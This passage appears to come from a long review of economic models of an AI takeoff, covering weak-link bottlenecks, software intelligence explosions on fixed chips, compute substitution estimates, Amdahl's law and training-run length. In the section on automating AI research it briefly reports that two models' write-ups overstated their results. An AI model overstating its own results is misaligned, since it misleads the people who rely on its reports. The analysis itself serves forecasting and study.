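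0.5% + x/(1−σ)

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. With σ at 0.3, each percentage point of x adds about 1.4 points of growth, because the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks. Growth can therefore be rapid only if machines take over the remaining tasks rapidly.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving very rapidly, but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline.

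### Weak links in research

The software loop needs research to speed up, but not the whole economy, so Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the argument to individual research fields. Amodei asked how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. Jones answers that it depends on three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and σ between tasks.

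If AI is infinitely good at its tasks, the pace of progress per dollar is multiplied by

[h(1−s)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here h is the fraction of today's human research tasks that people still do, and s is the share of research spending, about a third, that already goes to machines and other non-labour inputs. The exponent is larger than in the software example because a laboratory can spend the money it saves on the tasks that still need people.

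Suppose σ is 0.5, which makes the exponent −2, and AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks. Then h is 0.75, h(1−s) is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, and progress is at most 0.5^(−2) = 4 times as fast. The table extends this case and adds a column for machines that become only ten times as productive, assuming they already do half of all research tasks.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
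|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 4.1 times | 9 times |
| 80% | 9.6 times | 56 times |
| 90% | 14 times | 225 times |

AI that is a little over ten times as productive can speed up research tenfold if people still have to do a fifth of their tasks, but even infinitely intelligent AI can't if they still have to do half. The range of research tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does some of them.

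The main evidence for a σ of 0.5 is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which found about this value for the median field among hundreds in science and technology. But they measured how well researchers substitute for one another, not how well machines substitute for people. There is also informal evidence from economics. In a minute, a computer can run a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not improved by anything like that factor.

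The ceilings are lower if AI can't improve the other equipment in the machine share, such as microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI improves only half of that share and takes over no human tasks, the ceiling falls from 2.25 to 1.44. The model therefore supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation that mathematics will speed up more than drug development. Jones also points out a "double bottleneck", in which slow fields limit growth a second time because the economy needs progress in many fields at once.

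### Automating the last tasks sooner

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that economists' forecasts differ from AI optimists' because economists consider weak links a serious constraint. The two groups overlap more than this suggests. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year among both academic economists and employees of AI companies.

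Coey's main objection to Jones and Tonetti's model is that nothing in it is specific to AI. In the model, each new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task. Coey expects companies to direct their research at the bottlenecks instead, and cost disease gives them a reason to, since most of the money goes to human tasks. Farboodi and colleagues find a similar effect in their model of data. When tasks complement one another, capital flows towards the tasks for which data is scarcest, and automation keeps advancing. However, companies have had this incentive since 1950, and the pace of automation has stayed around 2% a year, slowing slightly since 2000. Coey's objection works only if AI makes it much easier to automate the hard tasks.

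Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. This changes the assumption that labour grows slowly, but it relieves a bottleneck only if digital workers can do the bottleneck task. Coey further suggests that AI could make research more productive, and that better machines could help people with bottleneck tasks without replacing them. Coey has not built a model with these changes, so it is unclear how much they would add to growth.

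Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) uses the same model but assumes faster automation. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, and objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. By the relationship above, 30% growth requires machines to take over nearly a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year. That is over ten times the historical rate and more than four times the rate in the computer industry.

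Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks, a result that depends on the same assumption. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, contrasts this result with Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration, but the two are compatible. With σ at 0.3, halving the share of tasks that people do raises the ceiling on output by a factor of about 2.7. The ceiling stops rising when automation stops, but if the human share keeps shrinking towards zero fast enough, output never reaches the ceiling.

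Researchers disagree about whether the human share can shrink to zero. Jones and Tonetti think we will still need people for several decades to calm a dementia patient at night, rewire a renovated building or run a kindergarten. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds checking AI's work to the list, and argues that the cost of this checking is the true bottleneck to growth. The economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can replace any human work, which would eventually remove every bottleneck.

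Machines could take much longer to do all physical work than all cognitive work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) works through an example in which physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work. If computing power grows by 22% a year, machines can do all the cognitive work after about 12 years and all the physical work after 92. If it doubles every year, those times fall to about 3 and 27 years. The factor of ten million is a rough guess, but with a gap anywhere near that size, physical work would remain a bottleneck throughout a ten-year takeoff.

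### Moving everyone to the last task

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that production could still grow a lot if a few tasks required people. If people must still do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen can move to it. That task then has twenty times as many workers, so production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of them. This would take about 11 years at 30% a year, or a little over four years if output doubled annually, as Binder expects of a fully automated industry. Binder thinks people will probably have found a way to automate the last tasks by then.

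The argument works even if σ is close to zero and nothing can replace the missing task. Binder also keeps Jones and Tonetti's assumption that workers move to the remaining human tasks. The two differ on how quickly machines take over the other tasks. Reducing the human share of tasks from 19% to 5% would take almost 80 years at the historical rate and about 32 at the computer industry's rate, whereas Binder starts with an AI that can already do nineteen of the twenty tasks.

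The room for growth also depends on whether the one in twenty is a share of the work people do today or of all tasks, including those that machines took over long ago. Binder's figure is right in the first case. In the second, people's share of tasks would fall only from 19% to 5%, which leaves room for slightly less than fourfold growth, or about five years at 30% a year.

Binder changes another assumption by measuring physical output instead of GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that every task is necessary for all output, but a factory that makes robots doesn't need more kindergarten teachers to expand. Cost disease could make childcare an ever larger part of GDP and hold down measured growth while the number of robots doubles every year. Weak links are therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of explosive GDP growth than to forecasts of an industrial explosion, unless the task that only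 people can do is part of building the machines.

If it is, growth depends largely on how many people can do the last task. If only a tenth of the workforce can learn it, production could double but not grow twentyfold. Training also takes time. Former office workers could carry materials on a building site within days, but would need years to become electricians. An economy that doubles every year would complete the twentyfold expansion in about four years.

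## Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

The argument for a software intelligence explosion depends less on the outside world than any other takeoff argument. The explosion would run in existing data centres, on chips that already have power, so nobody would have to do new electrical work, build a factory, obtain a permit or find a customer while it lasted. The company running it would only need enough money for electricity and salaries during the year or two that the argument covers.

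### Where computing power enters the loop

In one round of the loop, an AI working as a researcher thinks of a change to the way models learn, writes the code and tests it in a small training run. If the change helps, the company tries it at larger scales and then includes it in a full training run. The resulting model is better or needs less compute, and copies of it work on the next round. The company therefore needs chips to run the AI researchers, run their experiments and train the final model.

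Running the researchers is the easiest of these. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. That is enough to do the work of 20 million people, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher takes about as much compute to run as today's models.

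Experiments are harder to multiply than researchers. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so 20 million AI researchers sharing the same chips would each have thousands of times less computing power for experiments than a human researcher has now. Experiments already use most of the computing power available for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while final training runs used only 10%.

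AI agents that do research also compete for chips with the experiments they run. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures how much AI labour OpenAI's researchers use, valued at list prices. If agents started with 1% of a fixed stock of chips and became no more efficient, they would need the whole stock after their use had doubled fewer than seven times. Long before then, the company would have to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

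### Estimates of r for software

Whether the loop accelerates depends first on r, the returns to research effort. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They compared the growth of software efficiency in each field with the growth in published papers, a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is large. Only the estimate for language models has a 90% interval entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21).

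Papers are a poor measure of research effort because ideas move between fields. Language models rely on residual connections, for example, a technique that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, computing power 3.7-fold and software efficiency threefold. With a weight of two thirds on computing power, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. But this measure leaves out outside research that OpenAI benefited from. Including universities would probably lower the growth in effort and so raise r.

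Chan and colleagues use the estimates based on papers, which average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. With these values, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 24% less time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it has recently, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

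Nine doublings make software 512 times as efficient, which is less than three factors of ten. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before progress reaches its limits. If so, the limits would not interfere this early.

The timing is less certain than the threshold. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. Duplicated work normally keeps λ below 1. With the same r and the same method, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and almost four years if λ were 0.5. A modest change in λ can therefore determine whether a software explosion happens faster than new chip factories can be built.

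The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly. Some algorithms help far more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured software progress may be due to the extra chips, in which case r would be lower on a fixed stock. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run and treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Both of these choices make the estimates of r too low.

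### Two estimates of the compute bottleneck

Even an r well above 1 may not be enough for an intelligence explosion, because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The outcome depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The middle row of the table uses Ho and Whitfill's estimate that computing power accounts for two thirds of research spending.

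| σ between labour and computing power | Condition for an explosion | If r is between 1.2 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 | Met |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's share of research spending above 1 | Not met; the product is 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as technology improves | Not met |

The condition in the last row is so demanding that, if it held, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. The condition in the middle row is also demanding, because r would have to be above 3 even though labour can always replace some computing power and progress has no fixed ceiling.

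To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies responded when computing power became cheaper relative to researchers. If a company responds by using much more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes.

On this measure σ is 2.58, so a company can easily make up for scarce chips with more research labour. But the measure treats a unit of computing power as equally useful in any year, even though an experiment at a tenth of the size of the largest model needs far more computing power now than in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, counting how many experiments near the size of frontier models a company can afford. These experiments have become more expensive relative to wages because frontier models have grown faster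 than the price of computing has fallen. The second estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same data thus supports either an explosion or a firm limit, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier models. More efficient algorithms don't settle this by themselves, because they let a company do more with its experimental chips but also make the frontier model more capable by the same proportion.

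Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, but the later estimate for the same year puts experiments at nine times the final training runs. If the ratio was constant, its level doesn't affect σ. But if it changed over the decade, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong, because it effectively assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Many of the wage figures are also estimates from job postings and salary websites.

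### Ways around the bottleneck

Sceptics have also borrowed estimates of σ from other industries. Epoch AI used a figure of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which would limit software progress to about six times its present speed and rule out the tenfold acceleration on today's chips. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks any maximum below ten is implausible, because abundant AI labour could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of code. Manufacturing offers fewer such opportunities. His judgement is based on conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has observed the maximum.

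Davidson also argues that making researchers smarter has a different effect from adding more of them. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. Estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of adding workers, so they miss this kind of gain. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and even a company's best researchers currently have its chips to run experiments on.

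Davidson's best reply is that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of these experiments that the world could run has fallen over the past decade.

Frontier models kept growing during that decade, however, so it did not test progress on a fixed stock of chips. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence that efficiency in the main training stage has improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping a company until it had more chips. Cunningham and colleagues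 also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to have more chips, and would look for different ones if their stock were fixed.

AI could loosen this limit by getting better at predicting large results from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu assume that this advantage stays constant, in which case it doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. If AI researchers kept improving it, the same chips could run a growing number of useful experiments. People can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, but nobody knows how far this will work for new kinds of algorithms.

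Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10% to 40% chance of a very large explosion, meaning a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) within a year without more hardware. Davidson thinks differences within this range matter little at first. But by the formula for scarce inputs, a thousandfold increase in research labour speeds up progress 32-fold if σ is 1 and only about tenfold if it is 0.83, so the bottleneck would slow progress considerably before it stopped the acceleration.

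### Models with more than one kind of progress

Two models from 2026 don't require knowing σ in advance. Cunningham and colleagues include computing power for experiments in theirs, but ask only how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by a small step. They measure these steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research inputs also tripled, so the return to research is about 1. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. The loop therefore accelerates by itself if one extra point raises research productivity by more than about 15% (1/6.5). Anthropic engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and the company's models had improved by 16 points since the launch of its coding agent, which implies a gain of about 9% a point,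 below that threshold.

This suggests the loop was not yet strong enough, especially since the engineers probably overestimated their gains. But 9% is an average, and if the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the value of a point to rise as models improve.

They add that the acceleration could be brief. Suppose AI can improve a process that accounts for half the cost of training, but not the rest. Even if that process becomes free, the cost of training only halves. Some algorithms also have little room left to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

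*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two effects of better software. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, while greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do. An explosion requires both, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, a fixed AI workforce is spread over more and more tasks.

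Tadepalli calculates a version of r for each, getting 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency. Both 95% intervals include values below 1. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them, which is a more reliable finding. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

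The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which is a serious problem because the efficiency return is only slightly above the threshold. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and computing power were exactly 1, a return of 1.07 would fall below the threshold once computing power made up 7% of research spending. The actual share is probably more than half.

### Data for training AI researchers

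Better algorithms also need training data. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. A company can pay experts to produce more examples, so this kind of data is capital-responsive, but people may struggle to demonstrate work beyond their own ability.

A model can learn AI research by proposing a change to a training program, running it and seeing whether the result improves, much as models now learn mathematics and coding from answers that a computer can check. These experiments produce the data the model learns from, but they require more chips. A model learning biology may instead have to wait for laboratory results.

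How much this matters depends on where past progress came from. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Companies can filter out bad internet text only once, but AI could help create new practice problems indefinitely. Existing studies infer the role of data from published papers, so Ho and Whitfill want experiments that separate the effects of training data and algorithms by holding one of them fixed.

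### How much AI research AI can do

All these models assume a supply of capable AI researchers, and companies have begun to publish evidence on whether one exists. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. In Benjamin Jones's model of weak links, researchers' tasks make up two thirds of research costs, so automating about a quarter of those tasks covers a sixth of the total. With σ at 0.5, this makes research at most (5/6)^(−2) = 1.44 times as fast, however good the AI is. Jones's ceiling for the same quarter reaches fourfold only if all existing research equipment also becomes infinitely productive.

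OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the tasks researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for October.

| Task | Completed without human help in March | In October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so the agents would probably do worse on a random sample of research work.

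An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), found that by mid-August agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. But only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but the company had more chips too, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the agents.

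METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR put the time horizon of public models in November at up to 27 hours and found that it was doubling every 3.6 months. Tadepalli had used a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months. The faster pace would raise the capability return from 3.45 to just over 4 without changing the efficiency return. A long time horizon is also weaker evidence of research ability than it sounds, because the tasks come with a clear goal and often a score.

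Epoch AI tested something closer to invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Two models tried to develop a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. The test covers a single invention, so it can't show how often AI would succeed across a whole research programme. But it suggests that in October a lack of good ideas limited these models at least as much as a lack of computing power, since they had a budget for experiments and used it poorly.

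### Measuring the trade-off directly

An AI company could estimate σ most directly by giving similar teams random amounts of research labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive with people, and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

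Asking about a doubling would reveal little, however. The table shows how much research effort would grow if only labour increased, with labour and computing power weighted equally.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

A manager could hardly tell a 33% gain from a 47% gain, even though the first corresponds to a hard ceiling and the second to no ceiling. The difference would be obvious with a hundred times the labour. No company could hire that many people for an experiment, but it could give one team a hundred times as many AI agents as another and give both the same chips for experiments. The agents would have to be good enough to stand in for researchers, because otherwise the test would measure their weaknesses instead.

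Ho and Whitfill also propose checking whether algorithms that researchers discover in small training runs still work in large ones. This would test the assumption that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, but the final check needs a training run at frontier scale, which only a few companies can afford. Until one of them does it, outsiders could learn a good deal from companies' financial accounts. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on how much companies spend on running these systems.

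## Time that cannot be run in parallel

A million AI researchers can run many experiments side by side, but an experiment that builds on another has to wait for its result. An engineer needs almost 14 months to test whether a bearing lasts 10,000 hours at its normal speed and load. Testing a hundred bearings at once makes the answer more reliable but doesn't shorten the test. A plant breeder with one harvest a year needs six years to grow six generations of wheat, however many fields there are. Training an AI model is also sequential, because the training program adjusts the model in many small steps and computes each one from the result of the last.

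### When only part of a project speeds up

Suppose AI can speed up a fraction f of a project by a factor s, and nothing can shorten the rest. If the steps follow one another, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / [(1−f) + f/s]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, S can't exceed 1/(1−f).

For example, a 24-month project might include 6 months of unavoidable waiting. If AI does the other 18 months of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.18 months and the whole project takes about 6.2 months, which is 3.9 times faster. The table repeats this calculation for different amounts of waiting.

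| Waiting in a 24-month project | Other work 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 2.4 months | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1 month | 7.3 times | 20 times | 24 times |

Amdahl's law is the production function for scarce inputs with the elasticity of substitution, σ, set to 0.5. Benjamin Jones's model of weak links in research gives much higher ceilings at the same σ, because a laboratory can spend what it saves elsewhere on the remaining tasks. If AI eliminates all but a quarter of research costs, Jones's model caps the speedup at 16 times, compared with 4 under Amdahl's law. The higher ceiling doesn't apply when the remaining task is a six-month wait, because spending more doesn't shorten it.

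The fraction f is hard to know. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to AI agents that write chip designs. If writing the design takes up 20% of a project, making that step 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times faster. But the 20% is an assumption, and f rises if the agents also speed up specification, debugging or verification.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to science as a whole. If 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% is a chain of insights that each depend on the last, science can speed up at most tenfold. That limit matches Amodei's forecast for biology, but reaching it would require infinitely fast routine work. If routine work became ten times as fast, which the paper describes as plausible, science would be only 5.3 times as fast. The 10% is also a guess, and unlike a wheat harvest, each insight could come sooner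 if the thinker were faster.

### What it costs to finish sooner

Money can often save some time. Suppose a company has ten possible designs, exactly one of which works, and each takes a year to test. With enough money, it can test several at once instead of one at a time.

| Designs tested at once | Average time to success | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 years | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3 years | 6 |
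| 5 | 1.5 years | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1 year | 10 |

Going from one test at a time to two saves two and a half years and adds the cost of half a test. Going from five to ten saves only half a year and adds the cost of two and a half tests. The company can't get the answer in less than a year on any budget, and running tests in parallel saves no time if it needs the result of one test to choose the next design.

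Economists measure the trade-off between time and cost by the percentage increase in cost when a project finishes 1% sooner. *Research and Innovation in the Modern Corporation* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) studied it for 29 product innovations. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (Teece, 1977) studied it for 20 projects to build factories abroad with American technology, and found that speeding up raised costs more for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet commercialised. An industrial explosion would consist largely of such projects. But both studies cover ordinary business schedules, so they can't show what it would cost to finish a project in a tenth of the time.

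Some delay comes from how companies organise their work. Mansfield's later study, *The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (1988), compared about 200 firms. Japanese firms had a substantial time and cost advantage in machinery but not in chemicals. They also had a large advantage when they built on technology from outside the firm, but none when they developed their own. Frontier AI companies have less outside technology to borrow, so they may find it harder to save time this way.

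Companies also delay spending on purpose. The economist Frank Lichtenberg found that they tend to invest faster as a project nears completion. They probably wait to see from early results whether the project deserves more money. Cheap AI labour would weaken this reason for waiting.

### How many researchers can work at once

The software engineer Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people doing the work have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Growing a team from ten people to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. *Five Fatal Assumptions* (2026) treats this as an extreme case, since modest additions of staff do shorten most software projects. It argues that AI projects are harder to shorten because some phases must happen in order. For example, a team has to collect data before cleaning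 it and evaluate a model before deploying it.

AIs doing research would avoid some of these problems. The economist Philip Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects this to cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but doesn't expect that number to become unlimited.

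In standard growth models, adding researchers can speed up progress without limit. Doubling their number always speeds it up by the same factor, whether there are a thousand or a trillion of them. Trammell gives the counterexample of doubling a robot factory's productivity. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

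In Trammell's model, useful research effort also depends on "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing and coordinating research and combining the results. If these tools improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual condition that r is above 1 still decides whether progress explodes. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than technology, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

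Nobody has measured how fast these tools improve. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, to see when extra agents mostly duplicate work. This would test the effect of adding agents, but progress could also speed up because each agent gets smarter or because the agents think less alike. Trammell suspects that Einstein and Niels Bohr, who thought differently, made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

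### Generation time and the shape of a takeoff

Most equations for a software explosion let each improvement speed up research instantly. Ord instead treats progress as separate passes around the loop, each with its own generation time. If A_n is the level of capability after n passes and T_n is the duration of the nth pass, capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

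- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum
- A_n grows without bound

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, gave an example in 1985 in which doublings of computer speed take arbitrarily little time and their total time is finite. Suppose AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, speed reaches infinity after four years. If the doublings instead took 2, 1, ⅔, ½ and ⅖ years, and so on, they would still become arbitrarily short, but their total time would grow without limit, so speed would never reach infinity.

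Whether a singularity occurs depends little on how much capability each pass adds. If each pass takes half as long as the one before, adding one unit per pass is enough for a singularity. If passes have a fixed minimum length, then however large the finite gain per pass, capability stays finite at any date, because only a finite number of passes can be completed by then.

Growth can still be faster than exponential when each generation takes a fixed minimum time. Suppose capability starts at 1, each generation takes three months, and each adds the square of the current level. Capability then rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over 15 months. In the continuous version, capability reaches infinity after three months, when the version with separate generations has only doubled. A minimum generation time therefore prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it allows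 a very fast takeoff.

Ord thinks it plausible that each pass would improve capability by a constant percentage. Progress would then accelerate while passes got shorter, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they reached their minimum length, and level off as room for improvement ran out. If Solomonoff's passes could not take less than three months, computers would be 16 times as fast after 3.75 years, and their speed would then multiply by 16 every year.

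Rising growth rates are weak evidence of an approaching singularity. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would grow faster than exponentially but would still be finite at every date.

The exponent in Ord's equation, 1+λ−β, differs from r. Both are about 1.39 for the values Chan and colleagues use, but only because their β is close to 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the exponent is 1.3 and r is 2.

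*The Singularity Has a Distribution* adds a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. Like a fixed construction delay, this prevents a singularity for any value of r, even when ideas arrive at random times. But growth can still be extreme. In the version without randomness, with r at 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement becomes a millionfold one in 6.4 months and a trillionfold one in another 6.4. The proof doesn't cover systems in which some improvements take effect immediately, as some do in AI research.

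### Training runs and ways to shorten them

Training is probably the longest unavoidable wait in the software loop. Chan and colleagues say that current runs take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such waits could limit progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (2025) found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

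Training runs can be too long to be worthwhile, because a run that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit at 14 to 15 months. In a simple version of the argument, a company wants the best model by a certain date. A run of length T does work proportional to T, but uses technology that is T years old when it finishes. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the run's value is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1/g.

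Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of hardware improves 1.35-fold. Together these give a growth rate, g, of about 1.4 a year, which makes the best length for a training run about 8.6 months. If software progress became ten times faster, the best length would fall to about a month. The length of a training run is therefore partly a company's choice, and faster progress favours shorter runs.

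Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow such an explosion. Its central assumption is that software efficiency must double about five times before research becomes twice as fast. With retraining, it must double six times, because an AI company uses one doubling to train an equally capable model in half the time. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer. Chan and colleagues' values imply about 2.6 doublings without retraining, and therefore 3.6 with it. By their method, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

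This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training runs are still long and software progress is already about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinite capability.

| Doublings needed for research to become twice as fast | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
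|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long here. Some of this slowdown occurs because the model with retraining leaves only half the chips for research. The 30-day column is probably more realistic if companies have time to adapt, because one month is about the best length when progress is ten times as fast.

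A company can also improve the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or give it better tools and instructions. Ord notes that each round of these changes can take seconds, compared with months for the main training run and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making method. But the fastest changes affect only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. More efficient training shortens the main run, as long as the company can still divide the work among its chips. Forethought warns that the delay could be much longer if it can't.

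### Mathematics and fields that wait for matter

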